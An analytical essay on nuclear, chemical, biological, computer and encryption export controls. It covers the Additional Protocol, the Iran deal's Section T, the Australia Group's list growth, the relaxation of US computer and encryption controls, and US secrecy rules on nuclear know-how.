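Iraq had also exposed a problem with inspection. Under a standard NPT safeguards agreement, inspectors mainly account for nuclear material where the state says it has some. They could miss a workshop that makes centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most modern enrichment plants use, because it may contain no uranium.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency about its nuclear research and development, including work that uses no nuclear material, and about relevant imports. Inspectors can visit laboratories, uranium mines and centrifuge factories, sometimes at short notice. They can also ask to visit undeclared locations and take environmental samples over a wide area (Arms Control Association, 2026).

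The protocol requires states to report the manufacture of certain equipment and the export of items on an annex that closely follows the suppliers' trigger list. The list began as an informal understanding among exporters, but the protocol made it part of a binding agreement for any country that ratified, including countries that had no say in writing the list.

The IAEA also moved up the deadline for declaring a new plant. According to its 2026 report on Iran, states under the older rule normally had to submit design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the modified rule, known as Code 3.1, they must submit it as soon as they decide to build. Inspectors can then follow construction and check whether the plant matches its stated purpose.

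The NPT does not require states to accept the protocol, but 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear body, have ratified one. That is wide acceptance for such an intrusive measure, but its voluntary basis is still a serious weakness because a government planning a secret programme has the most reason to stay out.

### Conditions on selling enrichment plants

Until 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group mainly advised its members to show restraint in enrichment and reprocessing exports, and each government could decide what that meant. That year the members replaced this advice with criteria under which a buyer should be a party to the NPT in good standing and have both full safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. Suppliers of enrichment equipment should also seek terms that let the buyer run the plant but not copy it.

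The criteria make an exception while a protocol is pending, allowing a buyer to qualify through other arrangements with the IAEA, including a regional system of accounting for nuclear material. Argentina and Brazil have such a system and have not adopted the protocol.

In July 2026 the US government signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that departs from these conditions, which Washington itself had pressed for. The Arms Control Association's analysis finds that the agreement offers a route to Saudi uranium enrichment, possibly with American technology and up to 20%. It replaces the Additional Protocol with a bilateral safeguards agreement, which would give IAEA inspectors the protocol's extra access only at sites where the two countries cooperate. Inspectors could enter those sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, but they would not have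 this access to an undeclared workshop elsewhere. The administration calls the bilateral agreement an adequate substitute.

At the start of December, the Saudi nuclear agreement was set to take effect unless Congress blocked it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026). Other members of the suppliers' group can protest the sale but cannot stop it, because the group's guidelines are not binding. The association opposes the deal, but its point about precedent is fair, since Iran has long said it will not accept restrictions that apply to it alone.

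### The Iran deal and Section T

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, moved nuclear controls further upstream than any other agreement has. It capped enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years. That cap alone would have achieved little, because enriching uranium to 3.67% already takes about 64% of the work needed to reach 90%. The cap on quantity mattered more, because it let Iran keep only 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. Enriched further, that would yield under 8 kg of bomb-grade uranium, roughly a quarter of what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

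Other limits applied to equipment and research. For about ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges, and it could test only small numbers of a few named newer models with uranium. Inspectors would monitor the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. Any sale to Iran of goods on the suppliers' lists needed approval through a special channel. The Obama administration estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

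A cap on the number of centrifuges does not stop a country from developing better ones. A better centrifuge does more separative work, so the country needs fewer machines and a smaller building, which is easier to hide. Iran could take surplus machines out of use and bring them back later, but there was no way to remove what its engineers had learned from testing a new model. The deal therefore limited research to slow that learning.

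Section T of the deal's first annex covered weapon design. It barred Iran from developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, and from working on explosively driven neutron sources. Iran also needed approval for certain detonation systems and for the specialised cameras that record explosive tests. National secrecy laws had long restricted weapons data, but Section T was an international ban on a kind of calculation. Unlike the limits on enrichment, it had no end date.

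Nobody settled how to check the ban on modelling. A simulation needs no uranium and can run on ordinary computers, so the usual methods of sampling and accounting do not apply. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director-general, said that the agency's tools for this section of the Iran nuclear deal were limited. Russia argued that verifying it was not the agency's job. Day to day, the ban depended mostly on Iran's word, but it may still have had some value, because if documents or a defector revealed a breach, other governments would not have to prove that Iran had built anything.

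### Where Iran's programme stands at the end of 2026

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the deal's limits. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of non-compliance and triggered the deal's "snapback" clause, which restored earlier UN sanctions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Russia and China do not accept that the step was valid. When the deal reached its expiry date that October, Iran's foreign ministry declared all its provisions terminated, including the nuclear restrictions, according to The Times of Israel's *As 2015 deal fizzles out, Iran says it's no longer bound* (2025). Iran therefore considers Section T terminated too, although it was meant to be permanent.

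The legal demands on Iran are now stricter than they were under the deal. The restored Security Council resolutions require it to suspend all enrichment-related activity, including research, as well as reprocessing and heavy-water projects. The IAEA cannot tell whether Iran has complied. In June 2026 the agency reported that it had received no access to any of the four declared enrichment plants since the June 2025 bombing, which Israel and the United States followed with further attacks in February 2026. In the months before the report, it had inspected only the Bushehr power station. It could not say how large the uranium stockpile was or where Iran kept it.

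Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges much earlier, in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and they have not regained it. The agency therefore had no reliable count of Iran's centrifuges when the war began. Bombing can destroy a known plant, but nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges were stored elsewhere.

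In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto Security Council action, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says it will accept inspections again only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

Such an agreement looked closer in June, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that ended the war. Under a final deal, Iran's enriched uranium would at a minimum be diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision, according to Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU*. Dilution would undo separative work, so Iran would need longer to make a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reported that President Trump also suggested accepting a 15-year suspension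 of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, while Iran wanted a shorter suspension. On 12 November, however, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to focus on domestic matters. Iran's foreign minister had already said he saw no need to meet the Americans at that stage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

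### Did supply controls buy time?

Supporters of export controls claim that they delay weapons programmes, and some cases are consistent with this. Under American pressure in the 1970s, France gave up plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea never built a bomb, though American security pressure was a major reason. Iran obtained centrifuge designs in 1987 but did not begin enriching uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. Difficulty in buying parts slowed the work, but so did war, poor management and a negotiated pause, so nobody knows how much of the delay was due to export controls.

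Pakistan found another route, using enriched uranium for its first weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He returned home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistani agents then bought components from European firms, often in forms the trigger list did not yet describe.

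Khan later used his purchasing network to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network ordered parts from factories in countries with weak export controls and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia to Libya. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the group's lists did not apply to the factory that made them.

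The same episode also partly supports the case for controls. Libya had paid for thousands of centrifuges and received a weapon design, yet it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003. It could buy parts, but it lacked the engineers to assemble and run them. Because Libya had to buy abroad, intelligence agencies could follow its orders, payments and shipments, so the controls could help expose purchases they failed to prevent.

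R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, made the strongest case against relying on supply controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Kemp studied centrifuge development in about twenty countries and found that small teams with modest resources had often built workable machines, many with little foreign help. Simple early designs are enough for a weapons programme, which doesn't have to compete with commercial plants on cost. The skills and tools needed to build them were once rare but have spread with ordinary industry. An exporter's refusal to sell matters little if a country can make its own centrifuges. Kemp concluded that governments should put more effort into reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons.

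The argument is persuasive for a patient, reasonably industrialised country, but less conclusive for countries like Libya. Getting one machine to work is also much easier than running thousands together for months. Kemp's history helps to explain why so many states buy equipment even when they could build it, since they expect importing to save time. Blocking those imports delays them, though the delay will shrink as manufacturing improves.

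Export licences have no effect on machines that a country builds for itself, but the Additional Protocol still covers them because inspectors can ask about domestic manufacturing and research. The spread of centrifuge skills therefore makes inspection more important, and Iran's refusal to apply the protocol since 2021 has probably done more damage than a gap in any supplier's control list.

### The objection from Article IV

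Many governments without nuclear weapons regard the suppliers' rules as a breach of Article IV, the NPT's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. They object that a small group of exporters added conditions without consulting them. They argue that a state that has accepted IAEA safeguards has already given the assurance the treaty requires, and that refusing it an enrichment plant protects the market position of countries that have one.

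Unequal treatment makes the complaint stronger. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, from its rule on full safeguards. According to the Washington think tank AGSI, Saudi Arabia and Egypt have suggested that Arab states face a double standard: outside powers tolerated Israel's arsenal and let Iran enrich under the 2015 deal, but expected Arab governments to give up enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. Iran makes a similar argument. On 6 December 2026 its mission in Vienna said that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument caps enrichment at 3%, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

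Iran is right that the NPT does not cap enrichment at any level. Its claim about other instruments depends on rejecting the restored Security Council resolutions, which require it to stop enriching altogether.

The suppliers reply that Article IV protects peaceful uses "in conformity with" the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, so a state that misuses its programme cannot rely on the right. They add that controls make trade possible, because exporters would sell less if they could not trust the buyer. The Zangger Committee's 2015 paper at the United Nations argues that preventing diversion serves the treaty's aims and improves the security of all states. A right to develop nuclear energy also does not oblige any particular country to sell a given machine. The United States long had a policy of not spreading enrichment or reprocessing technology to more countries, as the Arms Control Association's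 *Nuclear Mirage* notes, while continuing to sell reactors and fuel.

That reply works well for decisions about what to export. But the treaty permits a state to enrich with equipment it has built itself and opened to inspectors, and the reply does not justify forbidding this. Governments that wanted such restrictions have had to negotiate them country by country, as in the Iran deal, or obtain a Security Council resolution. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in its 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States, but Saudi Arabia treated that promise as a voluntary exception and held out for different terms.

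## How export-control lists grow, and when they shrink

Governments began controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons before any treaty banned making the weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only their use. In 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used poison gas against Iran and had bought some of the precursors through legitimate trade, partly from Western firms. Several governments responded by requiring export licences for certain chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers exploited the gaps. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, which 15 countries and the European Commission attended in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*.

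The list from that meeting had five chemicals, and it now has 91. But lists do not always grow. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States repeatedly relaxed its limits on exporting fast computers and gave up most of its controls on encryption.

### How a supplier group works

The Australia Group, a voluntary arrangement like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 42 member countries plus the European Union and no charter. Australia always chairs it, and members meet once a year, usually in Paris. They decide by consensus, so any government can block a change to the lists (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Between meetings they sometimes use a silence procedure, under which a change passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

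The common lists determine which exports need a licence, not which ones a government must refuse. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides each application itself. Under the group's guidelines, reprinted in the United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), licensing officers should consider the buyer's record, whether the stated use is plausible, how reliable any middlemen are, and whether the goods could reach terrorists. They should refuse a licence if the goods seem meant for a weapons programme or there is a significant risk of diversion.

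Members also notify each other when they refuse an export licence. Suppose the Dutch government refuses to let a firm sell a glass-lined reactor to a particular trading company. If the same company then orders a similar reactor from a German firm, German officials have promised to consult the Dutch before granting a licence, though they may still approve the sale. Without this "no undercut" promise, a sale that one government refused would often go to a competitor in another member state. The group adopted denial notices in 1989 and the no-undercut promise in 1993, according to a table of its meetings from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

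A country that wants to join the Australia Group must belong to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, have working export controls, and make, export or tranship listed goods. All members must agree to admit it. India was the latest to join, in 2018. Governments can also pledge to follow the group's guidelines and lists without joining. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025, according to the Australia Group chair's statement (2026).

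### From five chemicals to 91

The dates of the main additions come mostly from FAS and from *Australia Group (AG)*, a year-by-year record kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

| Date | Addition | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Five "core" precursors | Iraq's purchases |
| May 1986 to May 1989 | A warning list of 35 chemicals, later 50 | Iraq's purchases, and gaps between national rules |
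| December 1989 to December 1991 | Chemical production equipment | Western firms' help in building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, Libya |
| May 1991 | Controls on all 50 precursors, and on 54 from June 1992 | Probably the Gulf War with Iraq |
| December 1991 to June 1993 | Pathogens, toxins and biological equipment | Evidence that dual-use goods were reaching biological weapons programmes |
| June 2002 | A catch-all rule, transfers by email, phone or fax, smaller fermenters and eight more toxins | The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters |
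| April 2005 | Certain aerosol sprayers | Terrorists' interest in devices for spreading agents |
| February 2020 | Precursors of Novichok nerve agents | The 2018 Salisbury poisoning |

Members gave the warning list to their chemical companies and asked them to report suspicious orders, but not all members required an export licence for the chemicals on it. The core list, which did call for licences, grew slowly, from five chemicals in 1985 to 13 at the end of 1990. In May 1991 members agreed to control all 50. By then companies had known about most of these chemicals for five years, which probably made licensing easier to accept.

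Growth then slowed. The list had 65 precursors at the start of 2020, when the group added 24 at once for the Novichok agents. The October 2025 version, the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025), has 91 and gives a Chemical Weapons Convention schedule for only 40 of them. Many of the others are common industrial chemicals. Seven are simple fluorine compounds, such as sodium fluoride and hydrogen fluoride, presumably all listed because a buyer who could not get one might use another.

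The equipment list is more selective. Chemical plants commonly use reactors, pumps and valves, so the list covers only those made or lined with corrosion-resistant materials, such as zirconium or glass. In 2002, members also added technology for making biological production equipment. A Western official described this as controlling "the equipment that can make the equipment" (Brugger, 2002, *Australia Group Concludes New Chem-Bio Control Measures*).

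At the same meeting, members lowered the minimum size at which a fermenter needs a licence from 100 litres to 20. They had designed the earlier lists with national weapons programmes in mind, but were now worried about terrorists, who could do harm with less material and weaker agents. They also agreed to control know-how sent by email, phone or fax. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* gives the example of a company that might now need permission to fax someone abroad a recipe for growing bacteria.

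The Australia Group sometimes removes items that no longer belong on its lists, according to *Australia Group*, a chapter its secretariat wrote for the World Trade Organization. The relaxations in NTI's record are minor, such as a wider medical exemption for one toxin in 2004. One likely reason is that a new entry burdens members little, since most sales still go ahead with a licence, while a government that proposed removing a chemical would share the blame if someone later used it in an attack. The consensus rule also lets any member block a removal.

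The lists keep growing as laboratory methods change. In 2024 the United States implemented the group's recent decisions by controlling exports of instruments that automatically synthesise peptides, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some are toxins. Members discussed artificial intelligence at their June 2026 meeting but announced no controls on it.

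### From "is it listed?" to "what is it for?"

Weapons makers can get round a list by ordering unlisted goods, so the catch-all rule of 2002 controls those goods according to their purpose. Suppose a firm receives an order for unlisted steel pumps. The firm needs a licence if its government tells it that the pumps may be for a chemical or biological weapons programme. If the firm itself knows they are for such a programme, it must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. In all other cases, the firm can ship the pumps freely.

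This applies the logic of the general purpose criterion to trade, but with a lower standard of proof. To block the pumps' export, an official needs only grounds to think that the buyer may intend a prohibited use.

When the Australia Group adopted the rule in 2002, the United States and most other members already had one in national law. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, doubts that the group would have adopted it if European Union law had not already contained one. The decision obliged newer members to adopt the rule too. According to the group's *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, it was the first export-control group to put such a clause in its public guidelines.

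Catch-all rules depend on intelligence about buyers, which small countries often lack. An exporter who asks few questions may never learn enough to have a duty to report. The no-undercut promise doesn't apply to catch-all refusals, so a firm in another member state may supply the same pumps without consultation. The guidelines only encourage members to tell one another about such refusals.

The Belgian prosecution over isopropanol, a solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin, shows a compromise between a list and a purpose test. The Australia Group has never listed the chemical, because a worldwide licence requirement would affect a huge ordinary trade in products such as paint and hand sanitiser. But in 2013 the European Union began requiring a licence to send isopropanol of at least 95% purity to Syria. Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies sent 168 tonnes of it to Syria and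 Lebanon without a licence.

An Antwerp court convicted the companies in February 2019. They said they had not known about the rule, and there was no public proof that the solvent had reached a weapons programme. Under a catch-all rule the case might have failed, because prosecutors would have had to show what the exporters knew or had been told. Here they only had to prove which chemical was shipped, how pure it was and where it went. A list limited to one country therefore made enforcement easier without burdening sales to other countries. But enforcement came only after the shipments had gone on for more than two years.

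The Australia Group's rules cannot bind states outside it. In April 2004 the UN Security Council partly filled this gap with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports and transhipment of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Brockmann traces the resolution largely to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear network a few months before the vote made the need for such controls more obvious.

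The resolution requires controls on end users, but it does not mention a catch-all clause or make the Australia Group's lists compulsory. Governments can choose how to comply. Most of those that later introduced export controls based them on some version of the group's lists, many by copying the European Union's list, which incorporates them. The group itself has gained only four members since 2004. Ukraine and Croatia joined by 2007, and Mexico and India joined later.

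### The complaint of discrimination

Under this arrangement, dozens of countries apply lists they had no part in writing. Governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, have objected to the group since its early years. They point out that they too have given up chemical and biological weapons by treaty, and they see extra licensing aimed at them as a breach of the treaties' promises on trade, such as Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also complain that rejecting a country's application to join implies that it is seeking such weapons.

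China has taken up the complaint at the UN. The General Assembly adopted China's resolutions on peaceful uses of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and many governments read them as criticism of the supplier groups. All the Australia Group's member countries voted against them or abstained. Kazakhstan, then the only country outside the group that had pledged to follow its guidelines, voted for all three, so a government can evidently find the lists useful and still resent how a small group of exporters uses them.

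The group replies that licensing is how a government keeps its treaty promise not to help anyone make these weapons. Like the nuclear suppliers, it argues that controls also help trade by giving exporters confidence in their buyers. It says members refuse an export only when they have a specific concern about diversion, and that the effect on total trade is minimal.

The group's legal answer is strong, but its answer on fairness is less convincing because it keeps its refusals confidential, so outsiders cannot check how often members turn down a country or why. The guidelines also let governments speed up licences for countries they judge to have excellent records, which leaves plenty of room for favouring allies. Brockmann recommends publishing more guidance and bringing in more countries. That would help, but wider membership would also make consensus harder to reach.

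### Computers that outgrew the limits

American controls on powerful computers developed in the opposite direction. Officials restricted these machines because governments could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and do other military work. Exporters needed a licence for computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones.

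| Limit announced or in force | Military buyers, tier 3 (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers, tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months, and the military limit rose 95-fold. The limits rose mainly because of mass-produced processors. In the 1980s a supercomputer was a rare machine with specially designed parts, and a handful of companies sold it to customers they knew. By the late 1990s manufacturers could build a fast server by putting several ordinary processors in one cabinet, and each new generation of processors raised the server's performance score. Machines that needed a licence when the government set the limit soon became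 standard office equipment. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a machine the government classed as a weapon.

Controls on ordinary computers were unpopular and hard to enforce. Dealers sold the machines in large numbers, and a buyer could add processors later or link several small computers. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a Stanford University study found that trying to control the spread of computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much and damage the credibility of export controls. When the administration raised the limit in 2002, it said that systems able to hold 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be sold in large numbers, and that other countries would sell them if American firms could not, IT World Canada reported.

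The argument about foreign sellers had been weak a few years earlier. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony of 1998 found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules. Manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3. Therefore, commercial pressure and the expectation of faster chips probably mattered more to the early increases than foreign competition.

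Congress, meanwhile, tightened the controls. In 1997 exporters shipped several fast computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. The rules had left exporters to decide whether a buyer was military. Congress then required them to notify the Commerce Department before selling such computers to countries of concern. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* describes this requirement and examines 938 of the notices. But each time the president raised the limit, fewer sales required notice.

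The limits rose because officials could no longer enforce the old ones at an acceptable cost, not because computers below the limit had become harmless. Designing a basic nuclear weapon does not get more demanding each year, and American scientists designed the first hydrogen bombs on machines far slower than a desktop of 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the executive branch for not working out, except for nuclear weapons, what countries of concern could do with computers at different speeds. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis to justify the change.

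### How encryption left the munitions list

Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Companies could readily export programs with 40-bit keys, which a determined eavesdropper could break by trying every key. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to find, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

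Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to do so, and it replied that the program was a munition. He sued in 1995. In April 1996 the federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the US Constitution. In December she ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech because it let officials block publication without adequate safeguards such as prompt court review.

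A month before that ruling, President Clinton had ordered control of commercial encryption transferred to the Commerce Department, which had its own licensing rules. Patel ruled against those rules too in 1997, and a panel of the federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. A court dismissed what remained of the lawsuit in 2003, so no higher court settled whether the old controls were constitutional.

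The policy was also changing for other reasons. At the end of 1996 the government allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, showed a machine costing under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The government dropped the key-recovery condition later that year. Rules issued in January 2000 allowed companies to sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review, and allowed anyone to post public source code online after notifying the government.

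Foreign supply was a much stronger argument for relaxing controls on encryption than it had been for computers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. Anyone with a copy of a program could reproduce it at no cost, and refusing an export licence did not stop a competent foreign programmer from writing another. Banks, online shops and browser makers also needed strong encryption to protect customers' credit card numbers, and they used the same software that could hide a spy's messages.

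The lawsuit probably most influenced the rule for public source code, which met much of Bernstein's complaint. Industry pressure and foreign competition better explain why the government relaxed controls on retail products, since the courts had said little about a company's right to sell finished software. But encryption stayed on the Commerce Department's list, with reviews and reporting duties for some products and a ban on sales to a few countries under embargo.

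### Why some lists grow and others shrink

*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines how dual-use technology affects arms control. It rates each technology on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

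If civilian and military activities look alike (low distinguishability), states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used (high integration), those inspections may expose many unrelated military and commercial secrets, and states will refuse them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for agreements. They expect states to do better when only one of these problems is present, and best with a specialised technology whose military form is easy to recognise.

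They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. By their own grading, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one gives moderate support and five are neutral. The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose rating changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

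Satellites became harder to control. Early ones had few uses and were easy to identify, and in 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. During the 1970s satellites became essential to armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics contributed to both outcomes, but in the records they cite, officials worried about these same problems.

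Their data exclude microprocessors, encryption and manufacturing methods because these are not weapons in themselves. They say most of the excluded technologies would rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. The first three ratings in the table below are theirs, and the last two follow from that remark.

| Technology | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart? | Military use | Civilian use | Export controls |
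|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No | Narrow | Narrow | Grew |
| Chemical | No | Narrow | Wide | Grew |
| Biological, since 1953 | No | Narrow | Wide | Grew |
| Fast computers | No | Wide | Wide | Shrank, 1996 to 2002 |
| Encryption | No | Wide | Wide | Mostly lifted by 2000 |

The two technologies whose controls shrank are the only ones of the five that both armed forces and civilians use widely. Distinguishability cannot explain the difference, since all five score badly on it. Wide civilian use alone is not enough to make controls shrink, or the chemical list would have shrunk too. The pattern fits the theory's ratings, but the theory's explanation does not carry over well to export controls. Vaynman and Volpe focus on secrets that foreign inspectors might see, and export licences do not give inspectors access. They put biology in the dead zone, which matches the lack of inspections under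 the Biological Weapons Convention, yet the Australia Group's list of pathogens kept growing.

The ratings explain more if they describe the listed items instead of the whole technology. The chemical industry is enormous, but the Australia Group licenses only a small part of its output and does not control isopropanol. In 1996 the computer limits also covered only a small part of the market. Once ordinary processors became fast enough to reach those limits, the government had to either raise them or start licensing office equipment. Encryption had no narrow group of dangerous products to control, because banks and spies wanted the same strength of protection.

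How officials define an item also affects whether its entry goes out of date. A sarin precursor is the same substance today as it was in 1985, so its entry stays current. A control on computers above a certain speed covers more of the market every year unless officials raise the threshold. Fermenters are also controlled above a certain size, but their size doesn't double every 15 months as computer speed does, and the amount of bacteria needed for an attack stays the same. In January 2002 the United States more than doubled its computer threshold, and that June the Australia Group cut the fermenter threshold by four-fifths.

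Five cases cannot rule out other explanations. The Cold War had ended, and computer and software companies had more to gain from exports than the makers of pathogen cultures did. Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest that states had little to gain from restraining the technologies they excluded, however hard those technologies were to inspect. Governments can also tighten controls again when they see a greater threat. In 2022 the United States again set performance limits on computing exports to China, this time for advanced AI chips, although computers were far more widespread than in 2002.

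## Controls on know-how and scientific publication

Export-control lists cover knowledge as well as goods. The Australia Group's rule on know-how sent by email and the American controls on encryption source code were attempts to license information that people can copy for free. Such information is harder to control than equipment such as a fermenter, because the supplier still has it after sharing it and nobody can take it back from the recipient. Scientists also routinely publish much of it.

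The United States has the most extensive legal controls on know-how and scientific publication. International agreements rarely go as far, but Section T of the 2015 Iran deal was an exception because it banned simulating nuclear explosions. The table lists the main American tools from strongest to weakest.

| Tool | Trigger | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | The information concerns nuclear weapons, the production of bomb-usable material, or its use to produce energy | Anything the government has declassified |
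| Patent secrecy order | A defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security | Inventions for which nobody seeks a patent |
| Licence for "technology" | Someone sends abroad the know-how for a listed item | Published information and fundamental research |
| Deemed-export rule | Someone in the United States shares that know-how with a foreign person | The same, plus sharing with permanent residents |

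### Restricted Data

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 act, which opened nuclear power to private companies. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from it.

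Unlike other American secrets, Restricted Data is secret even if no official has classified it and the government does not own, produce or control it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". If a private citizen thought of a bomb design and wrote it on a napkin, the government could hypothetically claim the napkin, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001).

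The rules in force are milder than the nickname suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the head of the Energy Department's classification office reviews it. That official must consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group get a bomb, and whether the public would benefit from its release. If significant doubt remains, the official must not classify it.

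The Department of Energy presumes that mathematics, physics and other basic sciences are unclassified, along with general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material. It presumes that details of the critical steps or components are classified. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private party generated outside a government contract, and the department must then publish a notice of the decision.

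An unauthorised disclosure does not declassify information, even if anyone can then read it in a library, although officials may review the information's status if the disclosure is credible enough. To avoid authenticating a leak, anyone with access to Restricted Data who sees some in a newspaper must not confirm that it is accurate or even that it is classified.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them on inventions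 the government had paid for.

The act covers private inventions too, and the inventor can ask for compensation. But it applies only to people who file for a patent, so it doesn't cover a scientist who publishes the same idea in a journal without filing. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering a cipher device. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within two months. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a U.S. House of Representatives report, covers such disputes over patents, cryptography and Restricted Data.

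### Licences for technology, and deemed exports

Commerce Department rules use "technology" to mean information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If a pathogen is on the list, a company's private method for producing it may need a licence too. The State Department runs a separate system for military items, with fewer exceptions. These controls are narrower than those on Restricted Data, because they apply only when the information relates to a listed item and someone passes it to a foreigner.

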